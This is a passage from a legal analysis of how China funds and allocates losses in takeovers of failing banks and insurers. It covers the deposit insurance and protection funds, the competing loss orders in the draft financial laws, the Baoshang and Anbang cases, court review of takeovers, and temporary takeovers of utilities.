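A takeover group needs money to keep a bank open, because depositors can withdraw their deposits long before the group knows what the bank's loans are worth. An insurer's takeover group has more time, but it still has to pay claims as they fall due.

A bank that is short of cash can borrow, because the loans it has made will eventually bring in money to repay the lender, but borrowing can't cover a loss. If a bank owes 100 billion yuan and its assets are worth 90 billion, borrowing 10 billion leaves it owing 110 billion against assets of 100 billion, and somebody still has to bear the 10 billion loss. China already has several sources of money for failing firms, but no general rule on who bears the loss during a takeover. The Draft Financial Law and the Draft Financial Stability Law would each set an order for who pays, but the two orders differ.

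### Where the money comes from

| Source | Present legal basis | Who pays in | Who manages it | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit insurance fund | State Council regulation of 2015 | Banks and rural credit cooperatives | PBoC | Repaying depositors; supporting a bank that takes on a failed bank's business |
| Insurance protection fund | Insurance Law and agency rules | Insurers | A dedicated fund company | Helping policyholders; lending to insurers or buying their shares |
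| Trust protection fund | Agency rules | Trust companies and some of their borrowers | A dedicated fund company | Supporting trust companies, including with short-term loans |
| Securities investor protection fund | Securities Law and agency rules | Securities firms | A dedicated fund company | Repaying clients of firms that the CSRC closes or takes over |
| Financial Stability Guarantee Fund | Government policy since 2022; both drafts would put it in statute | Financial firms and market infrastructure | Managers of the existing funds, under central coordination | Major risks to financial stability |
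| Provincial resources | No specific duty in the takeover articles | Provincial budgets and state-owned companies | Provincial governments | Capital for local banks |
| Central bank lending | PBoC Law | PBoC | PBoC | Cash loans, mainly to banks |

The deposit insurance fund is the most important of these for banks. Banks must join, and the fund guarantees each depositor up to 500,000 yuan at each bank, principal and interest combined. More than 99% of depositors are fully covered, according to the People's Bank of China's *China Financial Stability Report 2025* (2025). The fund does not cover deposits from other financial institutions. A customer with more than 500,000 yuan has an ordinary claim for the rest in the bank's liquidation.

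Under the 2015 regulation, the fund's manager can itself act as a bank's takeover group. If it does, depositors are entitled to their insured money within seven working days, which is hard to reconcile with keeping the bank open. The manager can avoid a mass payout by helping another bank take on the deposits. The regulation also requires it to choose the method that costs the fund least.

All banks paid the same deposit insurance premium rate at first, but since 2016 riskier banks have paid a higher rate. The deposit insurance fund collected 65.6 billion yuan in premiums in 2025 and ended the year with 130.4 billion, according to central bank figures in GMTEight's *Central bank* (2026), a financial news item. A year earlier it held 69.8 billion.

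Du Wenle and Pang Yadan of the law firm Han Kun describe the insurance protection fund's work in *保障基金在金融机构破产处置中的角色与清偿顺位* (2026), an article on the role of protection funds in bankruptcy. When a property insurer closes, the fund makes up part of what policyholders fail to recover. For life insurance, it prefers to support a transfer of the policies to another insurer, and it can compensate that insurer for resulting losses. The fund can also become a shareholder. After a crisis at New China Life in 2006, it bought 22.53% of the company and led the restructuring.

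Central bank lending has no fixed ceiling, but the current PBoC Law limits its use. Loans to commercial banks may last no more than a year. The PBoC may lend to a non-bank financial institution only if the State Council allows it, so an insurer's takeover group cannot count on central bank loans as a bank's takeover group can. The PBoC may not lend to local governments at all.

The Guarantee Fund is the newest source and the least settled. The government announced it in March 2022. Later that month the CBIRC said different industries and firms would pay different rates, so that the state and taxpayers would not bear the losses, according to Han Kun's *解读金融稳定法草案系列（一）* (2022), a commentary on the Draft Financial Stability Law. At the end of 2025 the PBoC was still raising money for the fund and improving its rules.

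### The order in the Draft Financial Law

Article 69 of the Draft Financial Law sets out the principle of "internal rescue first, external rescue later". The firm would have to exhaust its own means, collect what it is owed and recover its losses. Its shareholders and the people who control it would have to bear losses before anyone else. Main shareholders would have to add capital if they had promised the regulator they would or if the firm's recovery plan required it. Those responsible for the firm's trouble would also have to pay compensation and return dividends and any money they had taken.

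External money comes next. If the failure threatens a region's stability and market solutions cannot contain it, the province must use its own resources. The deposit insurance and industry protection funds take part "according to law". The Guarantee Fund is available when a major risk seriously endangers financial stability. As lender of last resort, the PBoC can provide cash at any stage, but it is not there to absorb the losses that remain.

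The shareholders' duty builds on existing rules. A second Han Kun commentary, *解读金融稳定法草案系列（二）* (2022), explains that regulators already require main shareholders of banks to promise capital when necessary, and to let other investors in if they cannot provide it. Shareholders of insurers and trust companies make similar promises. Han Kun warns that a statutory duty would change investors' expectation that they can lose only what they put in. That concern seems overstated for shareholders who behaved properly, since Article 69 ties the duty to add capital to a promise or plan they already know about.

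A greater difficulty is that the shareholders who caused the failure may have no money. Han Kun describes a city bank, evidently Baoshang, whose controlling shareholder took more than 150 billion yuan, nearly 30% of the bank's assets, and repaid nothing from 2018 onward.

Article 69 does not mention creditors, so it is unclear whether large creditors must take losses before a province or a protection fund pays. "Internal rescue" could mean only the firm and its owners, or it could include creditors too. Bail-in, a similar idea in international standards, makes creditors as well as shareholders absorb losses. The choice between these readings could be worth billions of yuan to a large depositor.

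### How the Draft Financial Stability Law differs

The 2022 consultation text, *中华人民共和国金融稳定法（草案征求意见稿）*, gives a numbered order in Article 28:

1. capital from main shareholders and controllers, and help from those responsible
2. private money, through mergers and restructuring
3. the deposit insurance fund and industry protection funds
4. provincial public resources, if regional stability is at risk and market solutions have failed
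5. the Guarantee Fund, for major risks

The 2022 text puts the protection funds ahead of the provinces. Article 69 of the Draft Financial Law mentions the province first but does not rank it against the funds. If a local bank needed 8 billion yuan, the deposit insurance fund, and therefore banks across the country, would pay first under the 2022 text. Under the Draft Financial Law, the province and the fund would have to negotiate.

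A fixed order of payment is quicker, and a poor province may have little to contribute. But provinces would lead the resolution of small local banks, and a province would have less reason to keep the cost down if its money came after the fund's. A fixed split, with the province paying part of every loss the fund covers, would address both problems.

The 2022 text is clearer about creditors. Under Article 32, regulators would cancel shares first, then subordinated debts, then ordinary debts. A creditor who received less than in a direct liquidation could claim compensation, but the text does not specify who would pay it, so it could become another cost without a place in the order. The second draft, of June 2024, still lets creditors claim compensation and has the regulators assess the shortfall and arrange payment, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's forthcoming financial stability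 law* (2024).

Article 48 of the 2022 text would also apply the law to resolutions already under way. If the final law keeps that article, a creditor's position could change partway through a takeover.

### Who could release the Guarantee Fund's money

Under the 2022 text, a national coordination mechanism would decide whether a risk was "major", direct the response and manage the Guarantee Fund. Article 68 of the Draft Financial Law gives the coordinating role to the central decision-making body for finance, presumably the Central Financial Commission, and extends it to the deposit insurance and industry funds. The State Council would write the detailed rules on raising and spending the Guarantee Fund's money.

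Neither text specifies who would approve a particular payment. The power to coordinate a fund's use probably includes the power to refuse a payment, but it is less clear whether the central body could order an industry fund to pay against its manager's judgment. For the deposit insurance fund, such an order could conflict with the duty to choose the cheapest method.

The PBoC could lend to the Guarantee Fund if it ran short of cash, though the 2024 draft makes this subject to a State Council decision, as Norton Rose Fulbright notes. Under the 2022 text, the fund would repay the loan from the proceeds of the resolution, its own returns and charges on the industry. Financial firms would therefore pay for the loan over several years.

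### A worked example

Suppose regulators take over Bank A, the hypothetical regional lender. Its books show assets of 200 billion yuan, financed by:

- 12 billion of shareholders' equity
- 8 billion of subordinated bonds
- 110 billion of personal savings, all within the 500,000 yuan limit
- 70 billion owed to large companies and other banks, none of it insured

The takeover group finds that the assets are worth only 170 billion. The 30 billion loss wipes out the equity and the subordinated bonds, leaving 170 billion of assets to cover 180 billion of other debts. Someone else must bear the remaining 10 billion loss.

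Current law specifies who pays, and in what order, only for bankruptcy. Under Article 71 of the Commercial Bank Law, a bankrupt bank pays liquidation costs and wages first, then personal savings, and only then other deposits. If we ignore costs and wages, savers would receive their full 110 billion yuan and the large creditors would share the other 60 billion, about 86% of what the bank owes them. The deposit insurance fund would repay the savers within days and then claim the same amount from the bank's assets in their place. It would lose nothing in the end, but it would first need 110 billion yuan in cash, most of what the real fund held at the end of 2025.

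The fund could instead pay 10 billion to a new bank that took on all of Bank A's remaining assets and debts. This needs far less cash and keeps the branches open. But the fund never gets the 10 billion back, and the large creditors, who would have borne that loss in a liquidation, lose nothing. On these figures, liquidation seems to be the cheapest method for the fund, which the rule requires it to choose. That could change if a hurried sale of the loans brought in less than 110 billion, because the fund would then lose money in a liquidation too.

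If the main shareholders also paid in 2 billion of promised capital and returned dividends under the drafts, the last 10 billion of losses would fall to 8 billion.

| Layer | Amount (billion yuan) | Present law | Loss absorbed under the drafts (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing shares | 12 | Worthless, but cancelled only through bankruptcy or another legal route | 12 |
| Money from main shareholders | 2 | Depends on earlier promises and regulators' orders | 2 |
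| Subordinated bonds | 8 | Cancelled if the bonds' terms allow it | 8 |
| Large creditors | 70 | Lose money in bankruptcy or by agreement | 0 to 8 |
| Province and deposit insurance fund | Not fixed | May contribute | Whatever remains of the 8 |
| Insured savings | 110 | Guaranteed by the fund | 0 |

If the authorities wrote down the large creditors' claims by the full 8 billion, each creditor would lose about 11% of its claim. The province and the fund would then pay nothing towards the loss. The example assumes that the authorities spare insured savings, which neither draft expressly requires.

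Bank A would still have no capital, so a buyer, the province or the fund would have to invest in it before it could operate normally. If customers withdrew 20 billion in the first week, the PBoC could lend that amount against Bank A's sound loans. The Guarantee Fund would not contribute unless the central authorities decided that the failure of this one regional bank seriously endangered financial stability.

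### What the funds paid for Baoshang and Anbang

At Baoshang, the authorities protected far more than the insured deposits. Du and Pang report that all personal savings were fully protected, as were corporate deposits and interbank debts of up to 50 million yuan, a hundred times the insurance limit. Larger claims were partly protected on a sliding scale. In the end, 99.98% of corporate customers lost nothing, and the overall rate of protection was nearly 90%. The PBoC and the deposit insurance fund provided the money.

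The published totals do not show exactly how much of it came from the fund. According to Caixin's *China's Bank Bailout Fund Spending Hits Six-Year Low* (2026), the fund spent 103.1 billion yuan on resolving risk in 2020, when Baoshang was among the major cases. It therefore spent at most that much on Baoshang that year. The fund's management company separately paid 6.6 billion yuan from its own capital for a stake in Mengshang, the successor bank. The People's Bank of China's *Income and Expenses of Deposit Insurance Fund in 2024* (2025) records that the authorities later moved this cost to the fund, so banks' premiums now cover it. The fund may recover some of the money through dividends or a sale.

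The fund has recovered little so far. Across all its cases, it recovered 0.4 billion yuan from bad assets in 2024 and 4.3 billion in 2025, when it also received 0.15 billion from the estates of bankrupt institutions. It spent 68.3 billion on resolution in 2024 alone. Bad loans can take many years to collect, so the total recovered should rise, but the fund probably won't get a large part of the money back.

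The insurance protection fund put more than 60 billion yuan into Anbang as capital. How much it recovers therefore depends mainly on what it can get for its shares in Anbang's successor, Dajia. The fund still controlled Dajia in 2022, so by then it had not recovered most of the money through a sale.

The pending revision of the Enterprise Bankruptcy Law would help the funds recover money. Du and Pang explain that Article 200 of the first draft would give a fund that has paid a customer the same rank in bankruptcy as that customer. The deposit insurance regulation already sets this rule for payments to depositors, and the draft would put it in a law and extend it to the other funds. But another article of the draft would change the ranking of wages and social insurance in a way that conflicts with the banking and insurance laws. The legislature would need to resolve that conflict before a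 fund could be sure of its rank.

### Does the money encourage risk?

The usual objection to protection funds is moral hazard, which means that people take more risk when somebody else will pay for the losses. A fully protected depositor has little reason to avoid a reckless bank, so the bank can attract deposits just by offering a higher interest rate.

The PBoC replies that risk-based premiums make reckless banks pay more, and that the fund intervenes early. Since 2017 it has required several hundred banks to correct problems, for example by raising capital or slowing their growth. The PBoC also says the Baoshang case upheld market discipline, because the largest creditors took losses.

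The PBoC has the better argument about shareholders, because an owner who loses the whole investment gains nothing when the fund repays depositors. Small savers are not a serious worry either, since few of them could judge a bank's loans even if they had to.

The objection is stronger for companies and other banks. They can assess a borrower, yet at Baoshang they recovered claims of up to 50 million yuan in full, although they were legally entitled to much less or nothing. The PBoC reports that smaller banks' share of deposits has risen by 2.4 percentage points since deposit insurance began, and counts this as a success. The rise may also mean that customers no longer distinguish between strong and weak small banks. A rule that large creditors bear losses before a province or protection fund pays would restore some of that discipline. It should allow an exception for a systemic crisis, when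 losses at one bank could set off runs at others.

### Are the funds large enough?

The deposit insurance fund is small compared with the banks it may have to deal with. The PBoC's 2023 stability report, which Du and Pang cite, counted 337 high-risk institutions with assets of 6.63 trillion yuan. If losses beyond these institutions' own capital came to 5% of their assets, they would total about 330 billion yuan, two and a half times the fund's balance at the end of 2025. The money taken from Baoshang alone exceeded that balance.

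More recent ratings are somewhat reassuring. Xinhua's *PBOC* (2025) reports that 3,217 of 3,529 banks, with 98% of the assets, were operating safely in the first half of 2025. The other 312 are therefore mostly small. But Chinese banks had total assets of about 445 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, so even 2% is almost 9 trillion.

The best reply is that these banks will not all fail at once. The fund collects more than 60 billion yuan a year, and in 2025 it spent only 13.6 billion on resolution, the least in six years. It collected about 400 billion yuan in its first decade, through the end of 2024, but by then it had already spent much of that on failing banks.

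Losses may have been larger than the fund's low spending suggests. The number of insured institutions fell from 3,761 to 3,112 during 2025, probably in large part through mergers. When a stronger bank absorbs a weak one, the fund may pay little or nothing, but the stronger bank takes on the bad loans. Some of the cost has therefore moved to other banks and their owners, including provincial governments.

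The fund looks adequate for a steady series of small failures, but not for several banks of Baoshang's size failing in the same year. The PBoC would then have to lend to it, and healthy banks would repay the loan through their premiums for years. The PBoC plans to build up the fund and arrange back-up financing for it. The Draft Financial Law sets no target size for any of the funds and no limit on their borrowing, so it is unclear how much of a large loss the industry would pay before taxpayers had to contribute.

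## What can the courts do?

A regulator does not need a court's permission to take over a financial firm. Once a takeover has begun, Chinese courts mainly assist by holding back lawsuits against the firm, and they take charge only if it later goes into bankruptcy. Owners can probably sue the regulator over the takeover, but Su, writing in 2018, knew of no such case. The pending bills would widen the courts' power to hold back lawsuits and have them confirm steps the regulator has already completed.

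### Before the takeover

The takeover articles do not provide for a court hearing, so a firm's managers may not learn of the takeover until they lose control.

A firm that expected a takeover could in theory apply for bankruptcy first, so that a court and the creditors would decide its future. Su argues that firms cannot do this in practice because a takeover takes effect immediately. A bank could hardly do it even in theory, because a court cannot declare a bank bankrupt without the regulator's consent.

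### While the takeover lasts

The courts' main role during a takeover comes from Article 134 of the Enterprise Bankruptcy Law. When a regulator has taken over a firm with major operating risks, or placed it in custody, it may ask a court to stay civil lawsuits against the firm and enforcement against its property. Without a stay, a creditor who won a judgment early could seize a building or a bank account and recover the whole debt, leaving less for other creditors. In an ordinary bankruptcy, enforcement stops when the court accepts the case, and Article 134 lets a court offer similar protection earlier. The Draft Financial Stability Law proposes broader stays that draw partly on this article. Another Han Kun commentary, *解读金融稳定法草案系列（四）* (2022), describes their effect as "quasi-bankruptcy protection".

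The article covers only cases against the firm, so a takeover group can still sue borrowers who have not repaid their loans. It does not require the court to grant a stay, and it sets no limit on how long a stay can last. It also does not mention arbitration or the firm's affiliates.

At least one court has applied Article 134 loosely. In 2021 a district court in Xi'an was enforcing a labour claim against New China Trust, one of the two trust companies under takeover. According to Han Kun, the company asked for a stay because of the takeover, and the court ended the enforcement, citing Article 134 and other provisions. The article allows the regulator to apply, and only for a stay. It matters little that the company applied instead, since the regulator's takeover group was running it. But ending enforcement rather than staying it could matter a great deal to an employee waiting to be paid.

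Creditors of a large firm may also sue it in dozens of cities, where courts may rule differently. Under Article 21 of the Enterprise Bankruptcy Law, new civil suits against a bankrupt company must go to the court handling its bankruptcy, but this rule does not apply during a takeover. Instead, the Supreme People's Court issues notices that send all the cases against a troubled company to a chosen court. Han Kun reports that the Supreme People's Court usually issues such a notice when a large company has serious debt problems, and that other courts then transfer their cases under the general rules of civil procedure. The notice does not override an agreement to arbitrate.

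The Supreme People's Court does not publish these notices, so it is hard to know whether it issued any for Anbang, Baoshang or the Tomorrow Group firms, or which cases they covered. Bringing the cases together is sensible, but a creditor who cannot read the notice cannot easily argue that it does not apply. The court does publish some general rules on jurisdiction, including rules from August 2018 that, according to Su, assign bankruptcies of financial firms to the Shanghai Financial Court.

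### What remains for a bankruptcy court

The Baoshang case did not reach a court until the last day of the takeover. The CBIRC approved the bankruptcy on 12 November 2020, and the Beijing No. 1 Intermediate People's Court accepted the case on 23 November.

By then the authorities had dealt with most of the bank's debts and left only the rest for the bankruptcy. Han Kun, describing a city bank that is evidently Baoshang, reports that the bank sent creditors a notice of the transfer with a reply slip and obtained their written agreement. Their consent removes much of the doubt about whether the takeover group could transfer those debts.

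In February 2021 the court declared Baoshang bankrupt. According to its ruling, the bank had assets of 447 million yuan at the end of October 2020, against debts of about 206 billion. The court could oversee the division of those assets, which came to about 0.2% of the debts. The regulators and the fund had already made the more important decisions, such as which customers would recover everything and which business the new bank would receive.

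In the 2023 article, Su describes the court's role in such cases as a final endorsement that makes the regulator's actions look more legitimate. Su thinks a regulator could complete the liquidation more efficiently without a court, since the law already fixes the order of payment and few assets remain. This underrates the court's power to reverse earlier transactions. Under Article 31 of the Enterprise Bankruptcy Law, an administrator can ask the court to reverse certain transactions from the year before it accepted the case, including gifts and sales at clearly unreasonable prices. For Baoshang, that year included the April 2020 transfer of business.

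This safeguard depends on someone being willing to use it. In a bank's liquidation, the court forms a liquidation group that includes the regulator, and a regulator is unlikely to challenge a transfer it approved a few months earlier. An outside administrator would be a more credible check.

The gap between the takeover and the court stage was longer at Anbang. In *境外金融机构风险处置案例两则评述* (2025), a study of foreign bank failures, Judge Fu Wang of the Shanghai Financial Court notes that the court has accepted the bankruptcy cases of Anbang Insurance Group and its affiliates, seven companies in all. The takeover had ended in February 2020, and the insurance businesses had moved to Dajia long before the court accepted the cases.

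A court played a larger part at Yi'an Property and Casualty Insurance, one of the four insurers that the CBIRC took over in July 2020. Yi'an entered reorganisation at the Beijing Financial Court in July 2022, as its takeover was ending, and the carmaker BYD acquired the whole company the following year. In a reorganisation, creditors vote on a plan, shareholders vote if it affects their stakes, and the court can approve the plan over some objections. This procedure provides a clear legal basis for changing a firm's ownership, which the takeover articles do not. However, Yi'an was a small online insurer, and the same procedure might be too slow for a bank with millions of depositors.

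### Can an owner challenge the takeover itself?

On paper, an owner can probably sue over a takeover. Article 12 of the Administrative Litigation Law allows suits against government agencies over expropriation, interference with a company's right to run its own business, and other infringements of property rights. Su argues that a takeover restricts or removes shareholders' property rights and so amounts to expropriation in practice. The right to run a business seems a better basis for a suit, because a takeover removes that right but leaves the shares with their owners.

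Su's difficulty is that no statute classifies a takeover. Takeover is not on the banking regulator's list of administrative penalties, and the laws on penalties, compulsory measures and litigation do not mention it. Without a classification or a decided case, lawyers can only argue from general principles. Neither Han Kun's 2022 commentary nor Su's 2023 article mentions a suit against a takeover decision since Su's earlier paper, so there is no known ruling on, for example, what counts as a "credit crisis".

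#### Who could sue, and where

A 2018 Supreme People's Court interpretation allows a company's shareholders' meeting or board to sue in the company's name if an agency interferes with its right to run its business. But at Anbang, the regulator's decision gave the functions of both bodies to the takeover group, so the group would in effect have had to sue the regulator that appointed it. A bank's shareholders' meeting is better placed to sue because the Commercial Bank Law does not suspend it during a takeover. A single shareholder would find it harder, because they would have to show a direct legal interest in a decision addressed to the company.

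The owner could first apply for administrative reconsideration, which asks the government to review its own decision. If a central regulator made the decision, the same regulator reviews it. It may correct a factual mistake, but it is less likely to admit that it should never have taken over the firm. The owner can also go directly to court, normally within six months. The Beijing Financial Court hears first-instance cases against the national financial regulators.

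#### Why a suit would seldom stop a takeover

Under Article 56 of the Administrative Litigation Law, suing an agency does not normally suspend its decision. A court can order a suspension at the owner's request if carrying out the decision would cause irreparable losses and suspending it would not harm the state or the public interest. An owner might meet the first condition, but a bank's owner would find the second very hard to meet, because returning control to the old managers in the middle of a crisis could start a run.

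Suppose the owners of Bank A, the hypothetical lender whose takeover the NFRA announces on 10 May 2027, ask for reconsideration on 20 May. The NFRA has 60 days to answer and can extend that by 30, so its decision could come in mid-August. If the owners then sue on 1 September, the court has seven days to decide whether to register the case and normally six months to give judgment. Judgment would then normally be due by early March 2028, and an appeal could extend the case to June.

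By then the first one-year term of the takeover would have ended. At Baoshang, the large creditors sold their claims within two weeks, and the business began moving to a new bank after about eleven months. Bank A's owners would save about three months by going directly to court, so they might get a judgment before a similar transfer of business, but not before a similar sale of claims.

Even owners who win may not get their firm back. Under Article 74, a court that finds a decision unlawful leaves it in force if cancelling it would seriously harm the state or the public interest. The court can instead declare the decision unlawful and order the agency to make amends or pay compensation. State compensation generally covers direct losses, and the shareholders of an insolvent bank would struggle to prove any. The owner of a solvent insurer that the regulator took over for breaking the rules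 would have the most promising claim, because those shares would have had some value to lose.

### What Article 70 would change

Article 70, in Chapter 8 of the Draft Financial Law, deals with the courts. The March 2026 text of the article begins with the principle that resolution by the regulators should connect with court proceedings in an orderly way. The official explanation given to lawmakers at the first reading in June describes the whole chapter in one sentence about market-based, lawful resolution, and does not discuss what courts should review.

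#### Stays and chosen courts

If the regulator applies, the Supreme People's Court may choose which courts hear all civil cases involving the firm and its related parties. This would give the current unpublished notices a clear legal basis, although the article does not require the court to publish them.

Courts may also stay civil cases and enforcement at the regulator's request. This goes further than Article 134 in two ways. A stay could cover cases in which the firm is the claimant, so the regulator could ask a court to pause a lawsuit the old managers had started. It could also cover the firm's "related parties", which the article does not define. The 2022 text of the Draft Financial Stability Law was narrower on the choice of courts, covering only affiliates so mixed with the firm that they were no longer really separate companies.

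The wider wording could affect people who have little to do with the failing firm. Suppose a builder has won a judgment against a property company that owns 10% of Bank A. If the property company counts as a related party, a court could stop the builder from enforcing the judgment against any of the company's assets. The draft sets no time limit for such a stay and makes no exception for wages or small claims. A court could use its discretion to protect the builder, but the article does not require the regulator to show that the stay would help Bank A.

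In arbitration, the firm applies for a pause and the arbitration body decides, and it can also refuse. None of these powers covers administrative lawsuits, so the regulator could not use Article 70 to pause an owner's suit against the takeover itself.

#### Are completed steps final?

The regulator may already have verified and valued the firm's assets, preserved them, registered claims and sold property before a court becomes involved. Repeating this work would waste time, and a buyer of a bank's loans needs to know the purchase is secure. The three pending bills therefore provide for the court to accept the regulator's work, though their terms differ.

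| Bill | What the court does with completed steps |
|---|---|
| Draft Financial Stability Law, 2022 text | Must recognise them if, after review, it finds no breach of law |
| Draft Financial Law, March 2026 text | Determines their validity according to law after review |
| Revised Enterprise Bankruptcy Law, first draft | They take effect once the court has reviewed and approved them |

Article 70 applies to steps completed "according to law" and puts the court's review before its finding on their validity, so approval is not automatic. The Chinese verb *rending* can mean either to recognise something or to determine what it is. An official could therefore argue that the court must approve the steps, while a creditor could argue that it may examine them first. The creditor's reading is better, because a review with only one possible outcome would serve no purpose. The 2022 wording more clearly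 gave the court a test to apply, though it also required the court to approve any step that passed.

In discussing the Financial Stability Law, Han Kun suggests that once a court has recognized a step, the bankruptcy administrator and the creditors may no longer be able to have it reversed. If so, the court's review would be their last chance to object that the regulator sold an asset too cheaply. But Article 70 does not require the court to notify or hear creditors, or specify whether the court should examine the price.

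The rest of the draft would also narrow what a court could find unlawful. A transfer made without creditors' consent may break the law today, but Article 67 would let regulators act without that consent, so the same transfer could pass the review. It would therefore be worth requiring the court to check the valuation as well as the procedure.

Some resolutions might never go through this review. If a merger or new investor saves the firm, no bankruptcy follows, and a court would examine the completed steps only if someone sued.

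Article 58 gives regulated firms and individuals a right to refuse when regulators act outside the law. Using this right is risky because Article 67 forbids anyone to obstruct a lawful resolution measure, and a manager who withheld a bank's seals would not know until much later whether a court agreed that the measure was unlawful.

### Compensation for creditors

The Draft Financial Stability Law contains a remedy that the Draft Financial Law lacks. Under its 2022 text, creditors and other interested parties who believe they received less than they would have in a direct liquidation can ask the authority that carried out the resolution to reconsider. If they disagree with its answer, they can sue for compensation. Fu confirms that the second draft of June 2024 still gives creditors and other interested parties a right to sue.

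The earlier example of Bank A shows how a claim would work. If its assets raised 170 billion yuan in a liquidation, the large creditors would share 60 billion after the savers were paid, about 86% of their claims. A company that had lent the bank 100 million yuan would recover about 86 million. If the authorities instead write down the large creditors' claims by 20%, the company keeps a claim for 80 million, and its compensation should be the difference, about 6 million.

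Compensation depends heavily on the estimate of what a liquidation would have raised. If a valuer estimates that a hurried sale would have raised only 160 billion, the large creditors would have shared 50 billion, or about 71% of their claims. The company would then get no compensation, because the 80% it received is more than it would have got in a liquidation. The authorities have an interest in the lower estimate, so a court that relied on their valuation would give creditors little protection. The court would often need to appoint its own valuer.

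Han Kun reads the remedy as an addition to existing rights, so a creditor could still bring an administrative suit against an unlawful decision or sue a company involved in the resolution for breach of contract. That reading is sensible, because the procedure can be unlawful even if the creditor receives a fair amount. But if the Draft Financial Law passed first, regulators could write down debts before creditors had this specific right to compensation.

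### What the bankruptcy revision would add

The revised Enterprise Bankruptcy Law would give courts more detailed rules for financial firms. According to *Insolvency 2025* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), its first draft allows five kinds of applicant: creditors, the firm itself, the regulators, agencies the regulators authorise, and the deposit insurance and other protection funds. Intermediate courts would hear the cases. If another law sets a special order for paying a financial firm's creditors, that order would apply.

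The draft would also allow bankruptcy on two grounds, insolvency or a regulator's determination that the firm has fallen far short of regulatory standards. The second would let a court start proceedings before a bank runs out of money, which could leave more for its creditors. But if the court simply accepted the determination, the regulator would be deciding the most important question in a case to which it is a party.

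Allowing creditors to apply would loosen the regulator's control over timing. The effect may be smaller for banks, because Article 71 of the current Commercial Bank Law requires the regulator's consent to a declaration of bankruptcy. The two laws should at least specify whether a court needs that consent before accepting a creditor's application.

The revision would also make it easier to reverse earlier transactions. *China Rewrites the Rules of Financial Failure* (Shan and Jia, 2025) reports that the one-year period would double to two years when the other party is related to the debtor, such as a controlling shareholder. This would help recover money from owners who had drained a bank. But the period is counted back from the day the court accepts the case, so a two-year takeover could use up all of it. Counting back from the first day of the takeover would solve the problem.

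The legislature began reviewing a second draft in August 2026. Xinhua lists changes on individual bankruptcy, protection from creditors, restructuring and cross-border cases, but mentions none on financial firms, so the second draft may treat them as the first did.

### How closely should courts review a takeover?

The main reason for limiting court review is the need to act quickly. Su warns that a delay can mean missing the best moment to deal with a bank's debts. Qi Lijie of Shenzhen University, whom Shan and Jia quote, argues that financial firms need a fast emergency procedure run by professionals, because their assets move easily and their failures spread. A judge who had to approve a takeover in advance would have a few hours to study the bank's accounts, and news of the hearing could start a run.

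Su expects that judges without technical knowledge would simply approve whatever the regulator decided. That seems a reason to train judges or appoint expert advisers, because judges who never hear such cases will not learn how to decide them.

Regulators can also be wrong, and a wrongful takeover can cost owners a company worth billions. Su's 2023 article adds that an agency can be captured, meaning it comes to serve the industry it regulates. Drawing on public choice theory, which treats officials as having interests of their own, Su argues that agencies may also pursue larger budgets and wider powers in the name of the public interest. A regulator might take over a firm to hide its own poor supervision, or favour one buyer over another, and an internal review is unlikely to expose either.

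Fu studies two foreign cases, which suggest that later court review need not prevent a fast rescue. In March 2023 the Swiss regulator ordered Credit Suisse to cancel bonds worth about 16 billion Swiss francs as part of its sale to another bank, UBS. The bonds ranked ahead of shares, yet shareholders received about 3 billion francs in UBS stock. More than 1,000 bondholders challenged the order in a Swiss court. Others sued Switzerland and the bank's former managers in New York, and a securities firm in Tokyo. In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled that the order lacked a sufficient legal basis, and the regulator said it would appeal. UBS had completed the purchase more than two years earlier, so the dispute is now about money.

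Fu mainly concludes from the case that the law should set in advance the order in which parties bear losses. The second draft of the Financial Stability Law does this, and keeps the order in the 2022 text. Fu knows of no Chinese lawsuit over the write-down of a bank's capital instruments, but thinks investors could one day argue that the terms were unfair or that a seller had misled them about the risk.

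The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, took over Silicon Valley Bank in California on 10 March 2023. It also took the 866 million dollars deposited at the bank's branch in the Cayman Islands, where it protected one type of account but not the other two. Because depositors with Chinese links held 99% of the money at the branch and the FDIC gave no reasons for its decision, the decision led to accusations of discrimination.

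The depositors persuaded a Cayman court to appoint liquidators, who then asked a New York bankruptcy court to recognise their role. The FDIC argued that a 1989 statute barred courts from reviewing its takeover. The court refused recognition for a different reason, which was that a bank and its branch could not use the procedure. The liquidators then sued the FDIC in Washington. The bank's parent company, in a separate bankruptcy, had also sued for $1.93 billion taken from its accounts.

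Fu thinks China is better placed to avoid such conflicts, because regulators often deal with a group's companies together and one court can handle all their bankruptcies, as at Anbang. Fu also doubts that China's deposit insurer could run a whole takeover without judicial review, because its power to do so is administrative and a court handling a later bankruptcy would have to examine the earlier measures. This is plausible, but judging by Baoshang, the court may examine them only after most of the assets have gone.

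Judicial independence is a further concern in China. The first draft of the revised Enterprise Bankruptcy Law would require local governments to set up bodies to coordinate bankruptcy work with the courts. Wang Xinxin of Renmin University, who contributed to the draft, told Shan and Jia that coordination means communication, without interference in the court's decisions. That distinction would be hard to maintain if a province led a local bank's resolution, owned some of its shares and also worked with the court hearing the case. Sending such cases to a court in another province would be safer.

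On balance, requiring a judge to approve a bank takeover in advance would be a mistake, but a prompt review afterwards would be worthwhile. Su proposes using specialist financial courts and a special timetable for these cases. The regulator could keep control of the bank during the review, and owners or creditors who won could receive money rather than a reversal of the resolution. Courts could review insurer takeovers more closely, because insurers' customers seldom rush to withdraw their money. A court could spend several weeks examining the takeover of an insurer before anyone sold its business or changed its owners.

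## Can the state already take over a company outside finance?

Chinese law gives officials no general power to run an ordinary company. The closest equivalent to a financial takeover is the temporary takeover (*linshi jieguan*) of a utility, such as a water plant or gas network, whose operator has failed to provide its service. That power depends largely on a contract between the operator and a local government. Other laws let the state use a company's property in an emergency or acquire its land and buildings. The Draft Financial Law would apply to some companies that own financial firms.

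A bank's takeover group can give orders to staff, sign contracts in the bank's name and decide how to spend its money. Officials who cannot do these things are not running a company, however much of its property they hold. For example, if a city government uses a bus company's vehicles for an evacuation, the company's managers still decide its routes, loans and pay.

### Temporary takeover of utilities

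Chinese cities often let companies run utilities under a concession, a contract that gives one operator the right to provide a service in an area for a fixed period. The Ministry of Construction's measures on municipal concessions, *市政公用事业特许经营管理办法* (2004), cover services such as water, gas, heating, public transport, sewage and waste. They give the local authority two grounds for a temporary takeover.

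Article 10 covers emergencies. The authority takes over a concession project if an urgent situation endangers, or may endanger, the public interest or public safety. The operator need not have done anything wrong. Article 18 covers misconduct. The authority must end the contract and cancel the concession, and may also take over, if the operator:

- transfers or leases out the concession without permission
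- sells or mortgages the property it operates without permission
- causes a major quality or safety accident through bad management
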